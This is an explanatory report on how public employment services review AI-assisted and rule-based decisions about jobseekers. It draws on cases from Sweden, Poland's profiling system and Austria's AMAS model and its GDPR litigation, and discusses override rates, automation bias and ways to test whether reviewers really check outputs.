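# Human review of AI-assisted decisions in public employment services: who reviews, when cases are escalated and when review can be reduced

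## What employment services decide with AI, and the forms review can take

A public employment service is a public body that helps jobseekers find work. It registers unemployed people, collects vacancies from employers and sends some people to training. In many countries it also pays unemployment benefit, or checks whether people still meet the conditions for it. Services differ a lot in how much of this they do. WAPES, their world association, surveyed 78 services with two partners. *Public Employment Services urged to boost response to labour market shocks* (2026), which presents the survey, reports that 38% of countries offer both income support and labour market programmes. The employee a jobseeker deals with is a caseworker, although the job title may be counsellor, adviser or work coach.

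Many public employment services are short of staff. *Trends in PES* (Jalvingh, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20 of the 32 services in the European network lost staff between 2023 and 2025. In Greece, each counsellor had an average of 665 clients in May 2024, according to the OECD's *Digital solutions for vulnerable jobseekers*. Services therefore automate work and appoint a reviewer to check the results. The reviewer may be the jobseeker's own caseworker or someone the jobseeker never meets.

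### The decisions, and how many services use AI for them

Profiling means sorting jobseekers into groups by a score or a prediction. The Flemish service, VDAB, uses a machine-learning model with more than 400 facts about each person to predict their chance of finding work within six months. Jobseekers with a chance below 35% go into a red group, which caseworkers contact first. Those at 65% or above go into a green group and get help if there is capacity. The OECD notes that a prototype of this model was right 66% of the time, compared with 58% for a rules-based alternative, but discriminated more against jobseekers of foreign origin.

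Employment services use AI to match jobseekers with vacancies. Finland uses an algorithm that compares skills, while in Slovenia a matching engine generates suggestions and a trained adviser makes the final choice. Services also increasingly use chatbots to give advice. Norway's chatbot handles as many enquiries a day as 70 to 80 advisers would, according to Nordic Labour Journal's *Nordic employment services adopt AI in reform drive* (2025).

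The remaining decisions, which affect payments, are whether someone is eligible for benefit, whether a claim looks fraudulent, and whether a claimant has searched hard enough for work. A separate OECD paper on social protection found that fraud detection is one of the main uses of AI across social programmes. However, many systems that decide on payments use fixed rules and no machine learning.

In 2024 the OECD's *A new dawn for public employment services* found that half of the services in OECD countries used AI, most often for matching. The newest European count is a little higher. In a survey from April to June 2025, Jalvingh and colleagues found that 19 of 32 services (59%) used AI and 17 had an AI chatbot. The European Commission's *Trends in PES* (2026), a news item about the same survey, gives 63% for profiling or matching alone, but a narrower category can't have a larger share,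 so 19 of 32 is the safer figure. WAPES gives only 4% worldwide for "AI-enabled tools such as chatbots". That is about three of 78 services, fewer than the 17 with chatbots in Europe, so the two surveys must have differed in whom they asked or what they counted.

These counts overstate how much AI decides. According to the OECD, 78% of services have a profiling tool, but only about one in six has one that uses AI. Advanced use is also concentrated in a few services. Pieterson (2025), in *Opportunities of AI within PES processes and services*, looked at 34 AI and advanced-analytics projects in 11 European services and found 22 in regular operation, 17 of them in Sweden, France and Flanders. The services he interviewed regarded profiling as a natural first project because staff use the score internally to support a decision that a person still makes. Whether that person really makes the decision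 still needs to be checked.

Evidence from scoring formulas and fixed rules applies to AI because the reviewer is in the same position. She has an output to review, limited time, and a file that may or may not contain the fact that matters. The evidence applies less well to the errors, because a faulty rule goes wrong for everyone who meets its condition, whereas a learned model's errors can be harder to trace to any one fact about the person.

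### One jobseeker, four outputs

Irena is an invented jobseeker, a 56-year-old payroll clerk whose factory has closed. The employment service in this example is also invented, but it combines the kinds of tools that real services use.

Irena registers online and uploads her CV. A program similar to France Travail's, described in the OECD's *Improving Public Employment Services through Artificial Intelligence in France and Greece*, extracts her skills from it and wrongly records a bookkeeping qualification. The error has done no harm yet. If the screen shows Irena what the program extracted, she can spot the error and fix it in a minute. If she doesn't, every later tool works from the wrong record.

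The profiling model then gives Irena a 67% chance of finding work within six months, instead of the 30% it would have given with the correct record. Under the Flemish cut-offs, this puts her in the green group instead of the red one, and she may wait months for help. Almost nobody could notice the mistake, because Irena doesn't know what the red group gets and doesn't meet the caseworker who might have doubted the score. In Greece, where the most job-ready people receive an automated plan instead of counselling sessions, more than half of jobseekers never meet a counsellor, and a meeting may last under 15 minutes, according to the World Bank's *AI in public employment services*. A caseworker can change Irena's group with a click, but can't give back the months she lost. If a score is too low instead, the service loses a few hours of counselling, and a caseworker would probably notice the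 mistake at the first interview.

Next the matching tool wrongly refers her to a vacancy for a qualified bookkeeper. If she applies, the employer turns her down and she wastes a week. If she sensibly doesn't apply, her monthly report lacks an application that the service told her to make, so it looks as if she failed to cooperate. A reviewer can still correct this by reading the vacancy as well as the report.

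Finally she asks the chatbot whether she has to file a report for a month in which she is starting a training programme. It answers no, which is wrong, and the service suspends her benefit for some days. This is an adverse decision: one that denies, cuts or delays a payment or service, or accuses the person of something. Irena notices at once, since the money doesn't arrive. The service can repay her, although it can't undo a missed rent payment, and she will have trouble proving her case if nobody kept the chatbot's answer. (Human advice fails in the same way. Sweden's unemployment insurance inspectorate, in IAF's *Arbetsförmedlingens automatiska beslut om sanktioner* (2020), describes three people whose caseworkers had wrongly told them they need not report for December 2019.)

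Irena's most visible error is therefore also the one the service can come closest to reversing. The bad score, which no one will complain about, may do as much damage.

### Full review, escalation queue, sample review

Under full review, a person checks every output before it takes effect. When Norway profiles jobseekers, for example, a computer suggests a category and a counsellor has to assess and confirm it. An escalation queue holds the cases that a rule or a model has flagged until a person reviews them, while the rest proceed. In sample review, a person checks a random share of cases, usually after the decision, to estimate the error rate.

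Jobseekers in Sweden file a monthly activity report, and the public employment service received an average of around 354,000 of them a month in 2021. WAPES's *Arbetsförmedlingen receives best practice award from the International Social Security Association* (2022), the Swedish service's own account, puts a manual check at five minutes, so checking every report would take about 29,500 hours a month. The service instead uses rules, without machine learning, to select reports for manual review. It sends a report to a person if, for example, the jobseeker skipped a mandatory activity, did not apply for a job she was told to apply for, or listed applications to identical jobs. The system marks all other reports as reviewed without anyone reading them. In 2020 the manual work took 116 full-time staff, compared with the 163 needed to check every report.

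The saving is 47 posts, or 29%, which is less than one might expect from a queue. Unless flagged reports take longer to review than others, that means about seven in ten reports still went to a person. Every flag in that list marks jobseekers who may have done too little, and a queue of this kind can't pick out errors that no flag covers.

A flag meant to send cases to a person can also fail. When a participant in a Swedish labour market programme misses the reporting deadline, another rule-based system prepares a sanction, and a person takes over if the participant sends in an explanation before the decision. IAF checked 376 of the 4,956 sanctions that this system issued in February 2020. In nine of those cases, the participant had phoned with new information. In eight of the nine, the information never reached the unit that decides, and the system issued the sanction automatically. In half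 of these eight cases, the caseworker had told the participant to contact the unit directly. In the other half, the caseworker had only written a note in the log.

In the same check, IAF judged that the system worked well overall but found eight sanctions with no legal basis, just over 2% of the sample. Because the sample was random, that result can be scaled up to about 105 wrongful sanctions in the month, with a 95% interval of 35 to 174. In all eight cases, the person had used up their 450 days of benefit, and the law does not allow a sanction after that. A different agency held the count of days, and caseworkers had no automatic access to it. A reviewer inside the employment service could have read all 4,956 files and missed all eight errors, which IAF found by asking the other agency for the data.

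A sample does little for most of the people affected, because about 97 of the estimated 105 were outside it. They get help only if someone traces the cause and then searches for everyone it affected, which is feasible with a faulty rule but may not be with a model. A sample is also likely to miss rare faults, since a single bad decision among those 4,956 had a 7.6% chance of being in IAF's sample.

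For Irena's four errors, the three forms compare as follows.

| Error | Full review | Escalation queue | Sample review |
|---|---|---|---|
| False qualification in her record | Reviewer sees it only on opening the original CV | Misses it, as nothing in the record looks odd | Unlikely to include her, but a run of such errors points to the CV program |
| Score too high | Reviewer may accept it, as it fits the false record | Misses it if the queue holds only low scores and missing data | Can compare past scores with who actually found work |
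| Unsuitable referral | Reviewer can stop it before it goes out | Picks it up late, as her failure to apply | Shows how often referrals are unsuitable, after the fact |
| Wrong chatbot answer | Impractical, since the answer is immediate | Works if her complaint reaches the reviewer | Works if the service stores conversations and someone reads a share |

Some services seem to have done too little review of any kind. Wills, in *Sweden*, reports that officials at the Swedish service began to examine an automated benefit system only after noticing that it had failed to produce some expected letters. They concluded that 10% to 15% of its decisions were probably wrong, and it was unclear whether anyone could still identify and correct them. The national audit office, Riksrevisionen (2020), later found that the agencies it examined did little to monitor fully automated decisions and that their manual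 checks of high-risk cases were also inadequate.

### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

Human review achieves nothing if the reviewer approves whatever the system produces. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The French data protection authority, CNIL (2024), also describes the opposite fault, rejecting the machine's suggestions on principle, and warns that human intervention can make results worse than the system would alone. Even diligent reviewers can show automation bias. The law firm DLA Piper points out that a reviewer who disagrees with a system may have to justify herself more than one who agrees, and where case volumes are high, that is enough to make acceptance routine.

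Services can easily count how often reviewers intervene. The override rate is the share of reviewed outputs that the reviewer changes. What one would like to know is the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs put before a reviewer that the reviewer detects. If $e$ is the share of outputs that are wrong, $c$ the catch rate, and $f$ the share of correct outputs that the reviewer changes by mistake, and if she changes every error she detects, then

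$$\text{override rate} = ec + (1-e)f.$$

The log gives only the left-hand side. Suppose two offices each review 1,000 outputs and change ten, and every change is justified. In one office ten outputs were wrong and the reviewer found them all. In the other a hundred were wrong, she found ten, and ninety people got a wrong decision with a human approval attached. Both offices report an override rate of 1%. The catch rates are 100% and 10%. (If the changes weren't all justified it could be worse still, since the ten outputs she changed may have been correct.)

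Telling the two offices apart requires finding out which outputs were wrong without relying on the reviewer. One way is blind re-decision, in which a second person decides the case without seeing the AI output and the service compares the two results. This takes staff time on cases that already look finished, which may be why an override rate is often the only number available.

### Three things a service has to settle

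A service that wants human review must first choose who reviews. The caseworker may know the jobseeker, but may also have 664 other clients. A specialist has more time for the file but has never spoken to the jobseeker. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild's (2025) summary of the European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the reviewer needs the power to override the system without fear of repercussions, and the information to understand and evaluate what it decided.

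Employment services also have to decide which cases reach a person. The EDPS (2026) advises matching the depth of oversight to the risk for the people affected, in addition to binding European duties on automated decisions. This principle is sensible, but Irena's score shows why it is hard to apply: a profiling output looks low-risk on the day it is made.

The last question is when a service can de-escalate, meaning review a smaller share of cases or review them in less depth, after a good record. The Swedish service advises starting small and automating only where control stays as good or gets better. To follow this advice, a service needs a way to measure control. The override rate isn't enough on its own, because it falls both when the system improves and when reviewers stop checking.

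## Poland's profiling system, where caseworkers rarely changed the result

From 2014 to 2019, local employment offices in Poland profiled every registered unemployed person. A computer program suggested one of three groups for each person, and caseworkers could accept or change the suggestion. They almost always accepted it. The program added up points using a fixed formula, without machine learning, but caseworkers had to review its result much as they would an AI output.

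Outsiders know an unusual amount about this system. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, went to court to get the scoring rules, and a research project led by the sociologist Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska studied the formula and the people who used it.

### From 24 answers to a profile

The program used 24 answers about each person. Eight came from the office's register: age, sex, education, work experience, foreign languages, disability, length of unemployment, and how often the person had refused the office's help. The caseworker entered the other 16 during an interview.

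Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe these interviews in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. The caseworker asked each question as if it were open, then ticked the option closest to the answer on a list that jobseekers weren't supposed to see, because the ministry feared they would tailor their answers. One question was about what the person was ready to do to improve her chances of finding work. The options included moving house, commuting more than an hour and a half each way, and taking a job without a contract, although Polish labour law requires a written one.

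Each answer earned between 0 and 8 points, with more points for worse prospects. The program added up the points on two scales, "distance from the labour market" and "readiness" to enter or return to it. It then applied set coefficients and compared the result with fixed boundaries to pick a profile. *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) lists some of the points. Irena, the 56-year-old payroll clerk, would have received five for being over 50, and seven more if she spoke no foreign language. Being out of work for one to two years added only two.

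### What the three profiles opened and closed

| Profile | Supposed employment potential | Help available | Share of jobseekers, 2015–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Highest | Mainly job placement; training, a grant to start a business and other help in justified cases | About 2% |
| II | Middle | Job placement and career counselling, plus possible access to training, work experience, subsidised jobs and help with moving | 63–68% |
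| III | Lowest | No regular programmes; two optional schemes and outsourced services, where the local office had them | 29–35% |

Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues took the shares from year-end counts in ministry statistics. People in profile II had more duties as well as more help, and those who refused to cooperate could lose their registration and the free health insurance that came with it. People in profile III were neither required nor entitled to take part in most programmes. Few offices ran the optional schemes, and those that did reached only a small share of people in profile III. The state audit office later concluded that the lack of support had helped to entrench their unemployment.

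The harmful error was therefore to assign profile III to someone who could have benefited from a training course. This error was hard to see because the person stayed registered and insured, and the office just invited them in less often.

### How often caseworkers changed a profile

Accounts of the Polish system usually say that caseworkers changed fewer than one profile in a hundred. That is correct for the first half-year, in 2014. According to the ministry's own report, as Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues cite it, staff changed 0.58% of profiles. Of the staff who did the profiling, 51.7% had never changed one, and 32% of offices hadn't recorded a single change. (The earlier field study cites a ministry letter under which 49.3% had changed a profile at least once. The two figures add up to 101%, so they probably come from slightly different counts.)

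The 0.58% figure shouldn't be applied to all five years, because caseworkers probably changed results more often later. The researchers' later publications give the share only as "below 4%".

Unless a third of Polish offices were tiny, chance can't explain why that many recorded no changes. If every profile had the same 0.58% chance of being changed, an office that profiled 1,000 people would have about a 0.3% chance of recording no changes. One understaffed office handled 60 to 70 people a day, so it would have reached 1,000 in about three weeks. Staff in the offices with no changes must have had a habit of leaving profiles alone, or some other way of dealing with results they disliked.

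In 2019 the researchers surveyed a representative sample of one caseworker in each of 190 offices. When a profile seemed wrong, 18% of caseworkers said they always corrected it, 40% mostly did and 9% did so about half the time. The remaining third said they mostly left it alone (24%) or never corrected it (9%). This is much better evidence of weak oversight than the override rate, because it covers only cases where the caseworker disagreed with the profile.

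### What made it hard to disagree

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, used interviews, documents and statistics to find out why staff who were critical of the algorithm so seldom overruled it. They concluded that the reluctance depended on context, including policy and how the office was organised. Staff also worked around the algorithm without openly correcting it.

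*How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) developed this into a general framework and applied it to the Polish system using qualitative and quantitative methods. Earlier research had looked for the cause mainly in the reviewer's own thinking, much of it through experiments on automation bias. The framework adds four groups of external factors: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. The project's earlier fieldwork and its survey contain examples of all four, although some would fit more than one group.

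Under the policy, caseworkers made the final decision. They had to type a justification to change a profile, but not to accept one. A highlighted message reminded them that the system recorded every change, and the ministry could check what they had written. Justifications were also hard to write because the law contained no criteria for assigning profiles. The ministry's handbook suggested one ground for a change, a mismatch between the jobseeker's attitude and answers. This helped when a caseworker suspected a jobseeker of lying, but was of little use when she doubted the formula. The ministry noticed that staff avoided changing profiles, and in late 2014 it added a list of ready-made justifications to encourage corrections.

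Caseworkers had little time to form a second opinion and little incentive to change a profile. In 2014 there was one caseworker for every 234 jobseekers, compared with one for every 665 in Greece. The average interview took 5.2 minutes that December, and 69% of interviews in 2015 took four minutes at most, or 15 seconds for each question the caseworker had to ask. Offices that got more people into work received extra funds, which they could pay out as bonuses. One manager told his staff to use the exception for "justified cases" to send motivated people from profile I on courses, since they were likely to find jobs afterwards. A caseworker who thought profile I too restrictive could therefore get round it with her manager's approval, without changing the profile in the system. Staff might see people in profile III only twice a year, compared with up to once a week for profile II, and one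 caseworker called it a big plus that she didn't have to take care of them. Moving someone from III to II would have added to a caseworker's workload and perhaps lowered the office's results.

Professionalism includes what caseworkers think their job is. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article from a Berlin internet research institute, reports that many caseworkers treated the computer as the definitive decision-maker, while others treated profiling as one part of a broader assessment. Caseworkers in the second group have their own view to compare with the result. But professional beliefs could also discourage caseworkers from disagreeing with a profile. Staff in the offices that Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska visited thought that most people in profile III had registered only for the health insurance and didn't want a job. Caseworkers who believe this have little reason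 to question a profile III, even with plenty of time and no fear of the ministry.

The technology limited what caseworkers could record. The list of reasons why someone might find it hard to take a job had more than 20 options, but it left out homelessness and a criminal record, both of which jobseekers had mentioned during the pilot. It also had no "other" option, probably because a computer couldn't have scored it. In the 2019 survey, 61% of caseworkers said that they heard an answer missing from the list in at least half of their interviews. Caseworkers therefore often couldn't record the fact that would have justified a different profile. They would also have struggled to say which answer had determined the result, because the ministry kept the scoring rules secret. It did help that they entered two thirds of the answers themselves.

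### Ways round the score

Suppose a homeless man is asked why he can't find work, and says that he has no address. Caseworkers told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska what they did in this situation. One ticked "too much competition" if she thought employers were put off by the missing address, and a lack of "job-seeking skills and self-presentation" if she thought the problem was hygiene. Another asked further questions until she found a difficulty that was on the list, such as poor health. Some made sure that he ended up in profile III whatever the score, since they considered him far from the labour market. (It's doubtful that this did him any good, given how little profile III offered.)

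Other answers were conditional. Jobseekers would say that they could commute three hours a day if the pay was good enough, and the caseworker had to decide on the spot whether that counted as a yes. Caseworkers also strongly influenced what jobseekers said. In the survey, 82% of caseworkers reworded the questions in at least half of their interviews, and all caseworkers at least sometimes helped jobseekers understand what a question meant.

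Some of this is ordinary interviewing, but some caseworkers deliberately used the answers to influence the result. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019), a chapter in an annual report on digital rights, adds that staff sometimes adjusted a profile to match what the jobseeker expected.

If a caseworker steers the answers towards profile II and then accepts profile II, she is recorded as agreeing with the program. The override rate therefore understates how much caseworkers shaped the results, and nobody knows by how much. Steering is a poor substitute for open review because no one checks it and the jobseeker can't see which answers the caseworker ticked. It can also help only those jobseekers whose caseworkers are willing to do it. Steering also distorts the data. The ministry used five months of profiling results to readjust the boundaries between profiles,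 and some of those results would have reflected the profiles caseworkers wanted.

### Faults that no caseworker could see

Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues examined the ministry's statistical reports and found faults much more basic than a missing option. Most profiling tools predict something observable, such as whether a person will still be unemployed after a set time, so a service can later check how often the tool was right. The Polish program was built to measure "employment potential", which nobody can observe directly.

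The system's designers tested the reliability of their measurement with Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that tends to be high when the answers to a set of questions rise and fall together. By convention it should be above 0.7, but they accepted 0.6. When alpha was too low, they changed the points given for answers. This raised alpha on the readiness scale from 0.395 in the 2013 pilot to more than 0.7, but the distance scale was still below 0.6 in December 2014. Alpha can't show what a scale measures, and questions about height, shoe size and arm length would also produce a high alpha. Points adjusted to raise alpha need not reflect a person's chance of finding work, which may be why speaking no foreign language counted seven points against a person and being unemployed for more than two years only six.

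The designers also decided what share of people should be in each profile before analysing people's needs. They first aimed for 20% in profile I, 60% in II and 20% in III, and later for 15%, 70% and 15%. They then set the boundaries between profiles to produce these shares. In practice, about 2% of people were in profile I and about a third in profile III, so the answers that caseworkers entered must have differed a lot from the data behind the formula.

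Nobody tested whether the profiles matched real differences between jobseekers. The ministry's documents instead took the lack of "mass opposition" from staff as a good sign, and proposed treating corrections as a signal that the tool had got someone wrong. Corrections were rare, but this was weak evidence that the tool was accurate, because the ministry had presented it to staff as objective and scientific and had made corrections laborious. One of the ministry's own reports noted that staff avoided making them.

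A caseworker with one jobseeker in front of her couldn't have discovered any of this. She might notice that a particular result looked odd, but the way the points had been tuned was only visible in the ministry's files. Correcting more profiles would have helped some individuals and left the formula as it was. (As with the Swedish sanctions imposed after 450 days of benefit, the reviewer lacked the information that would have revealed the error.)

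### No appeal, and a ruling on other grounds

Jobseekers were even less able to find errors. They had no right to contest a profile, and anyone who refused to be profiled lost their unemployed status. Some didn't know they had been profiled. One man told the researchers that his caseworker had just started asking questions, and he had to ask the researchers what the profiles were. A right to appeal might have partly made up for the caseworkers' reluctance to change results, because people who were refused a course would have had a reason to complain. Without that right, an error could remain until the caseworker corrected it.

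The challenge to the profiling system came from outside the employment service. In April 2016 an administrative court in Warsaw ruled in favour of the Panoptykon Foundation, which had asked the ministry to disclose the algorithm. The foundation's campaign also helped persuade the Human Rights Commissioner, Poland's ombudsman, to refer the profiling law to the Constitutional Tribunal.

The Tribunal ruled in 2018 that the law was unconstitutional because the Polish constitution requires a statute to regulate the processing of personal data. Parliament had let the minister list the data for profiling in a regulation, and the questionnaire used a modified version of even that list. The ruling wasn't based on the tool's accuracy or on how seldom caseworkers corrected it, and Parliament could have met the objection by putting the same list into a statute. The government instead abandoned profiling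 in 2019. By then few office staff defended it, and in an official evaluation that GISWatch cites, 44% of staff said the tool was useless in their everyday work.

### Telling agreement from passivity

ITA's *Human in the Loop* (2025), a Vienna technology assessment institute's notice for a talk by Sztandar-Sztanderska, describes the Polish caseworkers as "over-relying on algorithmic advice" and calls for additional safeguards. That description fits the third who left apparent mistakes alone. It is less clear whether it fits the rest, and we can't tell from the 0.58% figure because nobody knows how many profiles were wrong.

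The survey allows a rough estimate of how many profiles caseworkers thought were wrong. If "mostly" means three quarters of the time and "mostly not" means one quarter, the average caseworker corrected about 58% of the profiles that seemed wrong to her. If fewer than 4% of all profiles were changed, caseworkers thought at most about 7% were wrong. This is surprisingly low, given how often the questionnaire lacked the right answer. Maybe caseworkers exaggerated how often they made corrections, had already steered the answers, or didn't have time to form an opinion. They may also have disliked the tool but found its results acceptable, since most people landed in profile II, where a caseworker would often have put them herself.

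A blind test could have separated these explanations. A second caseworker would interview a random sample of jobseekers, without the questionnaire or the program's result, and choose a profile for each. If her choices matched the program's 99% of the time, the low override rate would reflect real agreement. If they matched only 75% of the time, caseworkers deciding alone would have disagreed with the program in a quarter of cases but usually accepted its result once they saw it. Some of that disagreement would be ordinary variation between caseworkers, so some jobseekers would need two blind interviews, by different caseworkers, to measure how often caseworkers agree with each other.

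The ministry could have used data it already had to check whether caseworkers steered results by adjusting answers to reach a particular profile. If they did, scores should cluster just inside that profile's boundary, at least in offices where staff had learned from experience roughly where it was. Answers changed after the program had displayed a profile would be another sign. The ministry could also have dropped the requirement to justify corrections in writing in a random half of offices. A sharp rise in corrections there would mean that caseworkers had been leaving profiles they disagreed with in place because of the paperwork.

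These tests would show whether caseworkers deferred to the program, but not whether they were wrong to defer. If two caseworkers independently put a homeless man in profile III, they may both be mistaken about what would help him. To find out, the service would have had to compare what happened to similar people who did and didn't get a course, but people in profile III were hardly ever offered one.

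## Austria's job-prospects model and European law on who decides

Austria's public employment service, AMS, started work in 2016 on a model called the Labour Market Opportunities Assistance System (AMAS). It estimated a jobseeker's chance of being in work for a certain number of days within a set period. AMS could later observe whether this happened, so the model avoided one of the basic faults of the Polish formula. AMS planned to require every caseworker to use it from January 2021, but the Austrian data protection authority banned it in August 2020. The two bodies spent the next five years in court, mainly over whether the caseworker or the model would be making the decision.

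That question comes from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies throughout the EU. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An employment service can argue that its decisions aren't based solely on automated processing because its caseworkers have the last word. The Austrian courts first accepted that argument, then found it insufficient, and finally accepted a stronger version of it.

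### What the model predicted

AMAS was a regression, a statistical formula fitted to the records of earlier jobseekers, and was simpler than the Flemish machine-learning model. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof's *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), a judgment of Austria's highest administrative court, lists the ten facts AMAS used: age group, sex, nationality group, education, health impairments, care duties, occupational group, previous career, the regional labour market and how long AMS had been handling the person's case.

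The model, developed by the research firm Synthesis Forschung, made two forecasts. In the version the firm documented in 2018, jobseekers had high prospects if their chance of working for 90 days in the next seven months was more than 66%, and low prospects if their chance of working for 180 days in the next two years was less than 25%. Everyone else was in the medium group.

PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, a trade-press report on the latest ruling, describes what each group was to receive. People with high prospects would get quick job placement, and those with medium prospects would get intensive support from the whole range of services. People with low prospects would keep access to 90–95% of support measures, far more than the Polish service offered in profile III, but not to expensive specialist training. The percentage is a share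 of the number of measures, and since the excluded ones were expensive, the low group probably lost a larger share of what AMS could spend on a person.

AMS wanted to concentrate support on the medium group, presumably because people with high prospects often find work unaided and expensive training is less often worth the cost for people with low prospects. The 2020 *Wiener Zeitung* essay *Jedem Arbeitslosen das Seine?* pointed out that employment services already sort people into target groups, such as older people or the long-term unemployed, and that every target group implies a forecast. AMAS only made the forecast explicit. This is a fair point, but an explicit forecast also gives the caseworker a result to defer to.

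Caseworkers were to discuss the result with the jobseeker and then choose the group themselves. If the jobseeker disagreed with the caseworker, the caseworker had to record this in the support agreement. The model left out motivation, people's ability to help themselves, addiction, debts and housing, so these were obvious grounds for changing a group. Several of these factors are more likely to lower a person's prospects than to raise them, so the power to change a result can hurt jobseekers as well as protect them. If Irena had been in the medium group and told her caseworker about her debts, the caseworker might have moved her to the low group, and she would have lost access to expensive training.

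The model also recorded only three levels of education: compulsory schooling, an apprenticeship, or a school-leaving diploma. The false bookkeeping qualification in Irena's record would have affected the model's result only if it moved her up a level. A real course that left her at the same level would also have had no effect, so her caseworker would have had to take it into account in the assessment.

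### The ban and the first ruling

The data protection authority gave two main reasons for the ban. First, it argued that a public body needs a sufficiently precise law to process personal data in this way, and that the law on AMS described the service's tasks only in general terms. Second, it argued that AMAS would make automated decisions under Article 22. AMS's internal guidelines left the final decision to caseworkers, but the authority argued that these guidelines didn't bind AMS, that nobody outside AMS could check compliance, and that some decisions might rest on the score alone. In court it added that caseworkers might adopt the score routinely because AMS had shortened its consultations.

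AMS appealed to the Federal Administrative Court, the lower of the two courts involved, which annulled the ban in December 2020. The court held that Article 22 concerns only decisions made without any human involvement, and that AMS had clearly instructed its caseworkers to decide for themselves. It set aside the argument about routine acceptance, reasoning that whether AMS did enough to stop staff from misusing the processing was a separate question from whether the processing was lawful, and wasn't part of the case.

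The court thus judged the system by its instructions and did not settle how caseworkers would use it. The ruling came too late to help AMS, which had deleted the system's data in the autumn, before the ban was to take effect on 1 January 2021.

### When a score already counts as the decision

The authority appealed in turn, and the Verwaltungsgerichtshof waited for the EU Court of Justice to decide a German case about credit scores. SCHUFA, a credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and passes it to banks. A woman who had been denied a loan wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated her score. The German court asked whether the score itself could be an automated decision, even though a bank, not SCHUFA, had refused the loan.

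On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. The article applies when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score, and SCHUFA's calculation was automated, which met the second condition. On the third, the court relied on the fact that the bank almost always refused a loan when the score was insufficient. A score therefore counts as the decision when the organisation that receives it "draws strongly" on it, in the official English wording.

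The court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its method to the applicant, and the bank generally couldn't because it didn't know the method. This argument applies less well to an employment service, since AMS itself would have produced the score and chosen the group, and could have explained both.

If Article 22 applies, it prohibits the decision unless the person has explicitly consented, a contract requires it, or a law authorises it. Such a law must contain safeguards, including reliable statistical methods, measures to correct errors, and the person's rights to human intervention, to give their view and to contest the decision.

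### The reversal

The Verwaltungsgerichtshof set aside the first ruling two weeks later, on 21 December 2023. It agreed with AMS on the legal basis, finding the law on AMS precise enough to allow it to assess jobseekers' prospects. But it was no longer enough to rule out Article 22 that caseworkers made the final decision, since the court pointed out that the bank in the SCHUFA case had done so too. Training and guidelines might show that caseworkers didn't rely solely on AMAS, but AMAS could still be decisive in which group they chose for a jobseeker.

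The Verwaltungsgerichtshof sent the case back for a hearing because the lower court hadn't established how caseworkers would use the score, or how much weight they would give to other information. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof saw nothing in the law on AMS that would authorise AMAS as an automated decision, so if AMAS turned out to be one, the lower court would have to look for a legal basis elsewhere.

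The court also treated counselling as a service that AMS provides, unlike the official decision on whether someone is entitled to unemployment benefit. Jobseekers therefore have no legal claim to a particular support plan or to the measures in it. This makes the caseworker's review more important, because someone whom a caseworker wrongly left in the low group couldn't have sued for the training course.

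### The facts that carried the 2025 ruling

On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again annulled the ban. This time it examined how caseworkers were meant to use the score, and concluded that AMAS would not have been decisive. Mueller's slides from the Vienna Chamber of Labour, *Transparenz und Informationsrechte*, summarise the ruling by saying only that AMS staff made the final decision and could depart from the score. Caseworkers in Poland also had both powers but rarely changed a profile. The court's argument in favour of AMAS depends on the other arrangements that PPC Land describes.

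| Arrangement | Fault it could prevent | Record that would show whether it works |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers interview every jobseeker before assessing them | A decision from the score alone | Length of interviews, and facts in the notes that the model lacks |
| Training tells caseworkers to consider what the model leaves out | Treating the score as complete | Reasons caseworkers give for their choice of group |
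| Caseworkers may, and sometimes must, depart from the score | Belief that the score is binding | Changes by each caseworker, upwards and downwards |
| The system can't overwrite a correction | A correction that later disappears | A technical test |
| Caseworkers see an explanation and can ask a local AMAS representative to check a score | Inability to judge the score | Number of queries and how many found an error |
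| AMS monitors corrections and can step in | Routine acceptance | How often managers stepped in, and what changed |
| Each office has an ombudsman for complaints | Errors that the caseworker misses | Complaints upheld |

Some of these arrangements address problems that Polish caseworkers had. Unlike the Polish ministry, AMS would have explained its scores, and it planned to monitor corrections to find caseworkers who made too few.

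The right-hand column isn't part of the ruling. The court was judging a system that AMS had tested from the end of 2018 but never introduced nationally, and AMS had deleted the system's data. The court found "no indications" that caseworkers would treat the score as decisive despite their instructions. That is a reasonable finding about a well-designed plan, but it is weak evidence of how caseworkers would behave, because hardly any records that might have shown such indications can have been left.

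The court didn't allow an ordinary appeal, but the authority could still bring an extraordinary one, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), an entry in an EU agency's database. The entry doesn't mention any such appeal, and VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, a news agency report, describes the annulment as final.

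The system is not in use. The head of AMS, Johannes Kopf, told the news agency that AMS had lost almost all of an investment of about 2.5 million euros when it deleted the data, and that it wouldn't revive AMAS. AMS's account contradicts Eurofound, which writes that the ruling supports the system's "continued use", and PPC Land, which writes that a voluntary pilot continued during the litigation.

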